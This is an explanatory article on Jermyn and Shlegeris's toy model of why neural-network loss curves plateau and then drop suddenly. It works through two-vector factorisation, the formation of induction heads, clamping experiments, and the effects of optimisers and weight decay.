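# Jermyn and Shlegeris's toy model of S-shaped learning curves

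## Sudden drops in training loss and the explanation proposed

"Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves" is a short technical post about why neural networks sometimes improve suddenly in training after barely improving for a long time. Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris published it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, and GreaterWrong's *Adam Jermyn* page dates it to 30 November 2022. Jermyn and Shlegeris propose that sudden improvement is to be expected when a task needs several parts of a network to be right at once, because how fast each part learns then depends on how good the other parts already are.

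Shlegeris was at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jermyn was probably working independently by the time of the post. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which both men co-wrote the month before, lists Jermyn at the Flatiron Institute in New York. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* page says that his astrophysics fellowship there ended in 2022 and describes him afterwards as an independent researcher on AI interpretability and safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), from January 2023, gives no affiliation for him.

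### Loss, gradient descent and the S-curve

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software first sets the parameters to small random values, a step called random initialisation, so the first outputs are close to noise. It then computes the loss, a single number that is higher when the outputs are worse.

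Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the software computes a slope for every parameter, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. Each parameter then moves in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its slope. A parameter with almost no slope therefore hardly moves, however wrong its value may be. If changing a parameter would lower the loss only when another parameter changed too, its slope is zero.

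Training loss usually falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Some loss curves instead stay nearly flat for a long time (the plateau), then fall quickly, then level off. This shape is called an S-curve, and researchers informally call the sudden improvement a phase change, without meaning it as a claim about physics. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the near-synonym "phase transition" for any qualitative shift of this sort, without assuming that the shift is truly discontinuous.

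### The induction-head bump

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers, the networks behind modern language models, through training. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that select earlier tokens and copy information from them. In models with two or more layers, a particular kind of head, called an induction head, appeared within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

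Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where a good guess for the next word is "sat". Two heads in different layers produce that guess:

1. In the earlier layer, a "previous token head" copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head searches the earlier positions for one that carries "cat" as its predecessor. It finds "sat".
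3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data. A one-layer transformer cannot carry it out, because an attention head scores an earlier position using only the information stored there and at the current position. The position of "sat" holds no information that "cat" preceded it unless a head in an earlier layer has copied that information there.

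Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should do better late in the text than early. Before the window, the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss for language models). After it, the difference was about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and nearly the same in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. The overall loss curve also had a bump during this window, the only place where it became steeper again. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little of this ability to use earlier text.

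The overall loss shows a bump rather than an S-curve because it averages over very many tokens, and copying helps with only some of them. A sharp change in one skill therefore appears as a small irregularity in the total, and Barez and colleagues point out that most such changes are too small to show up there at all. The change looks much more abrupt when one measures the skill itself, as the comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens does.

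To check whether something outside the network caused the jump, Olsson and colleagues looked for a scheduled change in the training settings that coincided with the window and found none. Some small models trained on a different dataset also changed in the same way, though all the other models saw the same tokens in the same order. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each head could blend in information from the preceding token directly, which supplies half of the circuit. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This suggests that the delay may come from having to find two parts together, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent takes so long to find the pair and then finishes so fast. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *What needs to go right for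 an induction head?* that relatively little was known about how these heads emerge.

### Learning a single number

Jermyn and Shlegeris begin with a task in which nothing sudden happens. It has one component, where a component is a parameter, vector or matrix that must be near a target value for the model to do the task well. Here the component is a single number. The target is a, the model's current value is ã, and the loss is

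L = ½(a − ã)²

The slope of L with respect to ã is −(a − ã). Gradient descent moves ã against the slope, so over training time t

dã/dt = a − ã

The remaining error is r = a − ã. The target is constant, so dr/dt = −r, and the solution is r(t) = r(0)·exp(−t). The error shrinks by the same fraction over equal time intervals. The loss is half the square of the error, so it shrinks as exp(−2t).

Suppose the target is 1, the model starts at 0, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Over the first three steps, the error falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405, 0.328 and 0.266. After ten steps the loss is about 0.06. Each step reduces the loss by less than the one before. There is no initial plateau because the size of the gradient with respect to ã equals the error, so the gradient is largest when the model is most wrong.

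The same is true when the target is a vector. The loss is then a sum of terms like the one above, one per coordinate, and the slope along each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. A million numbers therefore converge in parallel as fast as one, so the number of things to learn can't by itself explain a plateau.

### The argument in five steps

An attention head is a different sort of object. It contains four matrices: the query and key matrices settle which tokens the head reads, and the value and output matrices settle what it copies. A head that reads the right token and copies garbage is useless, and so is one that copies faithfully from the wrong place. Jermyn and Shlegeris use the attention head as their example of a multi-component task, one that a model does well only if several components are near their targets at the same time. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

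1. Some tasks need several components to be right at once.
2. In such a task, the gradient on each component is scaled by how right the other components already are.
3. At random initialisation, all the components are nearly unrelated to their targets.
4. So learning starts slowly, because every useful gradient is weak, and it accelerates, because progress on one component strengthens the gradient on the rest.
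5. At least some of the S-curves that people observe in training arise in this way.

The claim about random starts is sound because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, the inner product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically around 0.1 in size, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The claim about gradients follows from calculus, and it is exact when the network's output is a product of its components. Real networks also include other operations, so for them the claim is an approximation, and one would have to check its accuracy case by case.

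The argument depends most on its last step, which moves from algebra to a claim about real training runs. Other things can also bend a loss curve, such as a change in the step size, which is why Olsson and colleagues had to rule out a scheduled change. Jermyn and Shlegeris keep their claim suitably modest. They attribute "at least some occurrences" of the S-curve to multi-component tasks, and they close by asking readers whether they know of S-curves with a different origin. Their attention head is also generic, and they mention neither induction heads nor the forecasting of capabilities, so reading the post as a theory of either goes beyond what it claims.

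### Earlier versions of the idea

The core mechanism was nine years old by then. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, whose layers multiply and add but apply no nonlinear operation in between. Such a stack can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, but it learns quite differently, with long plateaus and rapid drops. From suitable starting conditions, each independent pattern in the data comes down to two numbers, a and b, one for each layer of weights, and their product has to reach the strength s of the pattern:

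τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ sets the time scale. The bracket is the remaining error, as in the single-number case, but it is now multiplied by b in the equation for a and by a in the equation for b. When a and b are both close to zero, both change slowly, even though the error is at its largest. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although some directions still lead to lower loss. If a and b start equal, their product u obeys τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), whose solution is the S-shaped logistic curve.

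The contrast with the single number is easy to see with s = 1, τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001 in both cases:

| Training time | Loss, one number | Loss, product of two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.254 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

By time 1, the loss for the single number has mostly gone, while the loss for the product has fallen by about one per cent. Most of the product's improvement comes between times 2 and 4. Saxe and colleagues also found that stronger patterns are learned sooner, with learning time roughly proportional to 1/s. A nonlinear network they trained on the same task followed similar curves, though they warned that this similarity probably depended on the problem.

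The post cites Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022). *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* studies a task in which partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions. The input is a random string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at k positions that the network has to discover. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a guess with two of the three positions right correlates with the answer no better than a guess with none. Many kinds of network still learned the task, usually suddenly after a long plateau.

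Barak and colleagues used a million training runs to test whether the network finds the answer by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of the runs did. How long a run took depended heavily on its random initialisation and little on the order of the data. They propose that the gradient at the start already differs slightly between the relevant and irrelevant positions (a difference they call a Fourier gap), and that training steadily amplifies this signal with no visible change in the loss. Jermyn and Shlegeris say only that their picture is consistent with this explanation.

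The agreement is closest in a simplified network that Barak and colleagues built to prove theorems about. Its output is a product of k factors, each with one weight that matters, and the gradient on any one of those weights is the product of all the others. With three factors, each gradient is 0.01 when every relevant weight is 0.1, and 0.25 when every relevant weight is 0.5. They proved that when there are three or more factors and a large number of inputs, such a network, started with all its weights equal, spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In two of their wider networks, which used polynomial operations in place of the usual ones, the error began to fall straight away, so not every network that learns the task has a plateau.

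The earlier work closest in subject to the post is a conjecture that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published in August 2022, as part of a study of grokking (a network's sudden success on new examples long after it has memorised its training data). They suggested that phase changes occur in any circuit whose parts have to work together, though they labelled the idea speculative. Their example was the induction circuit. They had trained a two-layer transformer on random tokens in which one stretch appears twice, and it learned both a previous token head and an induction head, even though neither can lower the loss alone. The previous token head doesn't help by itself because the previous token in such data can't be used to predict the next one, and the induction head doesn't because it needs the previous token head's output.

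Neither half is useful without the other, so Nanda and Lieberum considered how gradient descent could get started. They thought a lucky random walk unlikely, and their task ruled out the possibility that one half first grew because it was useful by itself. They put most weight on the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains faint versions of both halves. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens picks up a little of the previous token, which is enough to make a half-formed induction head slightly useful. Each half then strengthens the gradient on the other. Nanda and Lieberum described this feedback in words for a real circuit, and three months later Jermyn and Shlegeris wrote down equations for it in a case small enough to solve. In a comment on their post, Nanda said he broadly accepted it as an explanation for much of what he had seen in his own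 experiments.

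## How two vectors learned together produce an S-curve

The simplest multi-component task in the post replaces the two numbers in Saxe and colleagues' equations with two vectors. The target is a matrix A whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, the product of one number from a vector a and one from a vector b. Such a matrix, written a bᵀ, has rank 1, because a single pair of vectors is enough to build it. The model has two adjustable vectors, ã and b̃, and outputs the matrix ã b̃ᵀ. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences:

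L = ½ Σ (aᵢbⱼ − ãᵢb̃ⱼ)²

Unlike numbers, vectors have a direction, so a random vector can have the right length and still be almost perpendicular to its target.

### Signal and shrinkage

In his comment on the post, Nanda said he found its algebra dense and offered a shorter route, which starts by multiplying out the square:

L = ½|a|²|b|² − (a·ã)(b·b̃) + ½|ã|²|b̃|²

Here a·ã is the overlap of ã with its target, and |ã| is the length of ã. The first piece is constant. The second lowers the loss, but only through the product of the two overlaps, so it vanishes if either overlap is zero. The third raises the loss whenever the output is large, wherever the vectors point. Gradient descent then gives

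dã/dt = a(b·b̃) − ã|b̃|²

db̃/dt = b(a·ã) − b̃|ã|²

The first term in each equation is the signal. In the equation for ã, it pulls ã straight towards a, with a strength equal to the other vector's overlap with its own target. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this mutual amplification between layers the "dynamical feedback principle" and uses it to explain several other training phenomena, including grokking.

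The second term, shrinkage, shortens ã at a rate set by the squared length of b̃, and it acts equally on the useful and useless parts of ã. With random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions, the signal's strength is about 0.1 and the shrinkage's is about 1, so at first the vectors mostly get shorter. But the signal counteracts the shrinkage in the part of ã that lies along a, while the rest of ã, spread over the other 99 dimensions, shrinks toward zero.

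Jermyn and Shlegeris describe the outcome in four stages, which they also saw in their numerical runs:

1. The loss falls at first because the random guess shrinks.
2. The loss then stays on a plateau, since the correct part is growing but is still tiny.
3. Once the correct part is large enough to matter, the loss drops rapidly.
4. Learning slows as shrinkage comes to balance the signal, and the loss levels off.

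The curve therefore has an early decay followed by an S. The product of two small numbers has no early decay because its output is close to zero from the start.

### A case with an exact solution

One special case of these equations has a solution in ordinary functions. Jermyn and Shlegeris didn't work it out, but it follows directly from what they wrote, and it shows how long the plateau lasts. Let both targets have length 1, and let both learned vectors start equally well placed, each with overlap u with its target and an irrelevant part of length r. The equations become

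du/dt = u(1 − u² − r²)

dr/dt = −r(u² + r²)

The relative growth rates of u and r differ by exactly 1, so u/r = (u₀/r₀)eᵗ, where u₀ and r₀ are the starting values. This ratio measures how well the vector points at its target, and it improves at the same exponential rate throughout training. Nothing new happens to it when the loss drops. With w = (u₀/r₀)²e²ᵗ and w₀ for its starting value, the full solution is

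D = 1/r₀² + 2t + w − w₀

u² = w/D and r² = 1/D

L = ½(1 − 2u² + (u² + r²)²)

The table compares a starting overlap of 0.1, which is typical in 100 dimensions, with one of 0.001, which is typical in a million dimensions. Both cases use r₀ = 1.

| Training time | Overlap, 100 dimensions | Loss, 100 dimensions | Overlap, a million dimensions | Loss, a million dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
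| 1 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.008 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The loss starts at 1 because the missing target and the unrelated guess each contribute ½. It then settles near ½, the loss of a model that outputs zero everywhere. In 100 dimensions the plateau is only a slight flattening of the curve, but it is clear in a million dimensions, where the loss falls by only 0.03 between times 2 and 6 while the overlap grows more than thirtyfold. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, credit Atanasov and colleagues with the name "silent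 alignment" for this kind of progress while the loss is flat.

The squared overlap reaches one half at about time 3.3 in the first case and 8.3 in the second, so a start a hundred times worse delays the drop by only five units of time. Halving the starting overlap adds about 0.7. The delay grows with the logarithm of the initial misalignment because the overlap multiplies by a roughly constant amount per unit of time on the plateau. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, derive the same dependence for products of matrices that already point the right way. With one factor, a small start causes no delay of this kind. With two, the delay grows logarithmically as the starting size shrinks, and with three or more it grows much faster, as a power law.

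Jermyn and Shlegeris say that the random guess decays approximately exponentially, but in the exact solution it follows a power law, with r² close to 1/(1 + 2t) during the plateau. The decay would be exponential if one vector kept its length while the other shrank. Here both shrink together, so each slows the other's shrinkage. Sabanayagam and Lucey get the same formula for a pattern that is present in a two-factor model but absent from its target. Exponential decay requires the vectors to have unequal lengths. The difference |ã|² − |b̃|² stays constant during training, so if b̃ starts out longer, it stays longer, and its length sets a minimum decay rate for ã. This matters little for the S-curve, since either way the guess fades before the correct part becomes large.

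The worked case also assumes that the two overlaps have the same sign. A random start has an even chance of giving them opposite signs, and then each signal first pushes the other vector the wrong way. The smaller overlap soon passes through zero, after which the two grow together as before, so the usual result is a longer plateau. Training runs into the saddle point at zero and stays there only if the vectors are equally long and their overlaps are exactly equal and opposite. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can arise naturally when a linear network with evenly sized layers is trained on one task and then on its reverse. In theory the network never learns the reversed task, but in simulations rounding errors eventually let it do so after an extremely long delay.

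### The effect of rank

A target of rank k takes k pairs of vectors to build, so Jermyn and Shlegeris give the model k pairs. When k is small and the vectors have many dimensions, the pairs barely interact at the start, and each goes through the four stages mostly independently. In their runs with 100-dimensional vectors, the loss at rank 10 had the familiar shape with a longer plateau. At rank 100, the highest rank possible, there was no plateau. The loss fell exponentially while the vectors shrank, then immediately began a slow power-law decline.

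Jermyn and Shlegeris explain the difference by span, the set of directions that combinations of the learned vectors can reach. A single random vector in 100 dimensions captures on average a hundredth of the squared length of any given target vector. Ten random vectors together capture a tenth, and a hundred capture all of it. At full rank, the learned vectors therefore span every target direction, and the signal is strong from the first step. The learned vectors also don't need to match the targets one by one, because many different sets of vectors produce the same matrix. In the rank-100 runs, the final vectors weren't parallel to the true ones, although their product was correct.

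Jermyn and Shlegeris add that the model learns different vectors at different speeds, which spreads out the drop. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) gives a small example. In a network with three hidden neurons, each neuron's contribution to the skill followed a nearly S-shaped curve, but the three rose at different times, and their sum did not match the single S-curve that the simpler theory predicted.

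The power-law tail probably has a similar origin. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), a study of learning-rate schedules, states that a single pattern's error decays exponentially, and that power laws arise when the error is spread over many patterns. A random rank-100 target contains patterns of very different strengths, some close to zero. The weak patterns take longest to learn, so the loss keeps falling slowly long after the strong ones are learned. With only a hundred patterns, the loss can resemble a power law for a long stretch of training, but not indefinitely.

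Jermyn and Shlegeris conclude that the plateau gets longer as the rank falls, because a learned vector has fewer targets it might start near. This is hard to reconcile with their results, in which the plateau is longer at rank 10 than at lower ranks and disappears only somewhere between 10 and 100. Having more targets does make a close start more likely, but the effect is small. Ten targets roughly double the best starting overlap, which by the logarithmic rule above brings the drop forward by less than one unit of time. Interference between the vectors could easily delay the drop by more than that. Saxe and colleagues had already found such interference in their equations, as a repulsive force between the weights for different patterns. In their simulations from random starts, it delayed learning relative to the formula for patterns that don't interact.

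The post's plots show signs of this. Lawrence Chan, another commenter, asked about bumps in the curves of overlap against time, where a vector's overlap with a target rises, dips and then recovers. Jermyn's best guess was that two vectors sometimes grow towards the same target until one has to switch to another. He showed a rank-4 run in which that seemed to happen, and noted that bumps never appeared at rank 1 or during the initial shrinking. Chan wasn't sure this explained the similar bumps in Nanda's grokking network, where it was unclear what would be competing.

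### Other optimisers, losses and penalties

Real language models don't train with plain gradient descent on a squared error, and Nanda asked what would change under more realistic conditions. Jermyn and Chan answered in the comments with quick experiments, most of them a handful of runs. Jermyn described his comparison of optimisers as "I tried a few times" rather than a quantitative study.

Adam is an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so parameters with weak gradients still move. With Adam, Jermyn saw much the same behaviour as before at ranks 2 and 10, but at rank 100 the plateau came back in every example he tried, along with many bumps. He suggested that Adam might make the vectors learn at more similar rates and so compete more. Chan warned against reading much into single runs. In his own rank-1 runs, AdamW, a variant with a built-in penalty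 on large weights, seemed only to speed everything up.

The rank-1 result fits later theory well. Sabanayagam and Lucey show that if each parameter moves by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, a pattern grows to a useful size in a bounded time, however small it starts. A simplified version of Adam behaves this way while the gradients are large compared with a small constant in its formula, and like gradient descent once they are not. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) also reports that Adam escapes saddle points more effectively than gradient descent with a small step size.

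It is harder to see why Adam, which shortens plateaus at rank 1, should restore one at rank 100. Rhee and colleagues' work on Muon, a newer optimiser that moves a weight matrix equally far in all the directions its gradient contains, suggests a possible answer. Under gradient descent, strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. Under Muon, all patterns grow at the same rate once the vectors have aligned. If both factors of a pattern grow steadily from zero, their product grows as t², where t is the fraction of the learning time that has passed, and the loss for a target of strength 1 is ½(1 − t²)². The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.44 in the first quarter of that time and to 0.28 by halfway, so the curve starts flat even though both factors are growing steadily. With a hundred patterns growing at the same rate, these flat beginnings would coincide instead of being spread over time. This resembles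 Jermyn's guess, but Muon isn't Adam, and nobody in the thread tested the idea.

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the right answer. Nanda expected this loss to be the better analogue of real networks and proposed treating the entries of the learned matrix as scores that the loss converts into probabilities. With this loss, Jermyn saw two plateaus at rank 2. He had trouble getting the rank-10 model to reach zero loss, and at full rank the model behaved as before. No one explained the second plateau. Nanda had wondered earlier whether rank 2 might produce an extra S-curve while the model matches learned vectors to targets, but Jermyn had found no such effect with the squared loss.

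**Weight decay** is a penalty that pulls every parameter towards zero. Chan ran it with ten random seeds and found that it prolonged the initial decay. In the worked case, this happens because a penalty of strength λ adds −λã to the equation for ã, so the correct part grows on the plateau at a rate of about 1 − λ instead of 1. The irrelevant part now decays exponentially. At λ = 0.5 the plateau lasts roughly twice as long. If λ exceeds the strength of the target, which is 1, the correct part shrinks too and the model never learns it.

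Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) describe the same effect geometrically in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*. The penalty adds a constant upward curvature to the loss in every direction, so a direction that led downhill from a saddle point can stop doing so. They gradually raised the penalty on networks that recognise handwritten digits and found five pronounced jumps in the error, each tied to losing the ability to recognise particular digits. However, these jumps come from changing the penalty rather than from training for longer.

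### Low-rank tasks without an S-curve

Jermyn and Shlegeris end by asking whether some low-rank multi-component tasks produce no S-curve. Their equations show that such tasks exist, because a plateau needs a weak initial signal as well as several components. If both learned vectors have length 1 and start at 45 degrees to their targets, the solution above gives losses of 0.50, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.003 at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. The loss falls fastest at the start, as it does for a single number, even though the task has as many components as before.

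Training on a related task is one way to get such a start. Saxe and colleagues trained a five-layer linear network to reproduce images of handwritten digits, then to classify them. It learned the second task faster than a network with small random weights, even counting the time spent on the first. The benefit depends on whether the earlier training has built up the patterns that matter for the new task.

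The shape of the curve also depends on the relative scale of the layers. Dominé and colleagues solved the two-layer linear network for layers of unequal scale. With equal scales, each pattern follows an S-curve, and as the scales move apart, the curve turns into a plain exponential approach. The large layer hardly needs to change, so the small one has a nearly fixed target and learns as if it were the only layer. Their result assumes that the large layer already covers the directions the task needs. In the rank-1 model, a long b̃ doesn't help while it still points the wrong way, because ã can then do little except shrink.

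Making both layers large has a similar limit. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) summarises research in which networks with small initial weights alternate between plateaus and sharp drops in loss, while networks with large ones stay close to their starting weights and learn almost linearly. A single pair of vectors doesn't get this benefit. If both start ten times longer at the same angle to their targets, the loss begins far higher, but the vectors soon shrink, and by time 3 the loss is 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the original start.

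## Whether the model explains how induction heads form

An induction circuit has more than two parts, so the two-vector model leaves out some of the difficulty of learning one. Jermyn and Shlegeris expected more parts to lengthen the plateau, but they didn't calculate by how much.

### Three or more components

Suppose that a model outputs the product of N numbers, that the target is 1, and that all N numbers start at the same small value x₀. The gradient on each number is the remaining error times the product of the other N − 1, so

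dx/dt = x^(N−1)(1 − x^N)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1, so the time x takes to grow to a useful size is about ln(1/x₀) for two factors and 1/((N − 2)x₀^(N−2)) for three or more.

| Number of factors | Escape time from 0.1 | Escape time from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |

With four factors starting at 0.01, each factor has reached only 0.1 after 4,950 time units, and the loss has fallen by 0.02 per cent. Almost all of the improvement comes in the last one per cent of the learning time. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the saddle point at zero. A small step of size ε in a useful direction lowers the loss in proportion to ε² with two components and ε³ with three, so each extra component makes the saddle flatter.

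Shrinkage makes learning harder for vectors. With three vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions, the signal on each is the product of two overlaps, about 0.01, while shrinkage has a strength of about 1, so even the useful part of each vector shrinks at first. The useful part still grows relative to the irrelevant part, but at a rate equal to the overlap, whereas with two vectors the rate was constant. If the three vectors start equally well placed, the drop comes at about time 24 in 100 dimensions and about time 11,000 in a million dimensions, compared with 3.3 and 8.3 for two vectors.

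### The attention head in the post

In the last example in their post, Jermyn and Shlegeris write an attention head as H = (AB)⊗(CD), where the four components A, B, C and D are low-rank matrices and ⊗ multiplies every entry of AB by every entry of CD. One product can stand for the query and key matrices and the other for the value and output matrices.

Jermyn and Shlegeris simplify a good deal. Their example leaves out softmax, the operation a real head uses to turn its attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Their loss, which they call "a totally artificial loss function", compares the learned head directly with a target head, whereas real training only scores the predicted tokens.

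Gradient descent moves the learned matrix Ã according to

dÃ/dt = 2ABB̃ᵀ · Tr[CD(C̃D̃)ᵀ] − 2ÃB̃B̃ᵀ · |C̃D̃|²

The first term is the signal, and the second is shrinkage again. The signal's strength depends on the trace, which measures the overlap between the learned product C̃D̃ and its target. At a random start this overlap is close to zero, and if it is negative, the signal pushes Ã the wrong way. Jermyn and Shlegeris conclude that the parts must first come close enough for the gradients to point towards a solution. They expect a solution to be nearby because many settings give the same head. For example, flipping the signs of any two matrices leaves the head unchanged. Their run with rank-2 matrices showed a plateau and then a sudden drop.

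The equation describes training as a steady drift, not a search that depends on luck. As with two vectors, a wrong sign at the start should usually lengthen the plateau rather than trap the model.

### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Singh and colleagues presented the most direct test of these ideas on real attention heads. They first extended the toy model to three vectors and trained it with some of them fixed at their final values, a method they call clamping. Clamping one vector shortened the plateau, but the loss still fell in an S-curve. When they clamped two, the remaining vector learned along a smooth exponential curve. This suggested that a real circuit could be separated into its parts by clamping more of them until the rest learned without a plateau.

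They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each training sequence contained two characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. There were 50 character classes and 5 labels. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model couldn't memorise them and had to read the answer from the sequence.

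The model soon reached about 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five labels. It had learned that the answer was one of the two labels shown, and it gave them roughly equal weight. After a plateau, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels not included in its training data.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with different parts of the circuit clamped. They fixed the outputs of each part rather than its weights, because networks trained from different random starts store the same information along different directions, and a second layer can't easily use the output of a first layer taken from another network.

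| Clamped throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Where a first-layer head looks | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's part | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
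| First layer's part and copying | Matching | Closer to an exponential |
| First layer's part and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The iterations are probably training sequences rather than gradient steps, since a full run covered a million sequences in batches of 32.

From these curves, Singh and colleagues identify three interacting subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the current token to that copied information, and the third copies the right label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and assumed that the third was easy. Changing the data supported this division. Adding character classes slowed the learning of matching but not of label copying, and adding labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model.

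Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the multiplicative mechanism. They clamped a second-layer head's attention pattern and varied how much of its attention went to the correct label. With perfect attention, the model learned copying exponentially. As the pattern got worse, the exponential slowed, and when the head attended equally to both labels, the usual plateau and drop returned. One would expect this if the gradient on copying depends on how good matching already is. When the head attended only to the wrong label, learning was exponential again, because the model learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. This resembles the toy model, where flipping two signs at once makes no difference.

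But the evidence has gaps. None of the clamps left the previous-token subcircuit to learn alone, so its smooth learning is only inferred from the other runs. Fixing one factor of a product at its target should make the drop come earlier, yet fixing where a first-layer head attends made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because this step was never the slow one. Clamping the first layer also made the remaining task slightly easier, because it kept apart information that the second layer normally has to separate.

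The models were also very small (a standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop), and the data were synthetic. Singh and colleagues compared the shapes of loss curves but didn't fit the three-vector equations to them. So the results support the claim that interacting parts produce the drop, but they don't show that the toy model could predict when the drop happens.

The circuit is better described as a product of stages, each of which is a sum over several heads, than as a pure product. Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and their contributions were added together. The strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and so did all the others together without it. Any one head could learn the task alone, though more slowly.

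### Why the early signal is weak

In the toy model, the early signal is weak because random vectors are almost perpendicular to their targets. In later theories of attention, the signal is weak instead because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly over the context, so the one useful token contributes very little.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, study a model that must learn which of T tokens matters and how to transform it. Each token is a vector of d numbers. Near the start of training, the equations are approximately

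dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(T√d)  and  dΔa/dt = w/(T√d)

Here w measures how well the model has learned the transformation, and Δa is the extra attention score of the useful token. Both start at zero. Even with uniform attention, w grows slightly, and after that w and Δa speed up each other's growth. Zucchet and colleagues compare this feedback to that in deep linear networks, so their theory supports the multiplicative account. It also predicts that the plateau lasts about ½T√d·ln(εT√d), where ε is a constant close to 1. Doubling the sequence length slightly more than doubles the plateau, and repeating the useful token within the sequence shortens the plateau.

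In a more realistic two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the plateau grew as T^0.80 and d^1.29, whereas the theory gives exponents of roughly 1 and 0.5. The same mechanism seems to apply, but the exact formula doesn't.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyse a whole induction circuit with softmax attention. With idealised data and all weights starting at zero, they prove that training can change only 19 quantities, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of these mattered at the end of training, and they correspond closely to Singh and colleagues' subcircuits. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only those three to change, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

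They also prove that the three parts form in a fixed order when N labelled items are in the context:

1. The output step comes first, after a time proportional to N. Uniform attention returns the average of everything in the context, which includes the correct label, so copying that average already lowers the loss.
2. Matching comes next, after a time proportional to N². Its signal is weaker because the untrained first layer passes on only a faint trace of each label's item.
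3. The previous-token step comes last, soon after matching, because the other two parts now give it a strong gradient.

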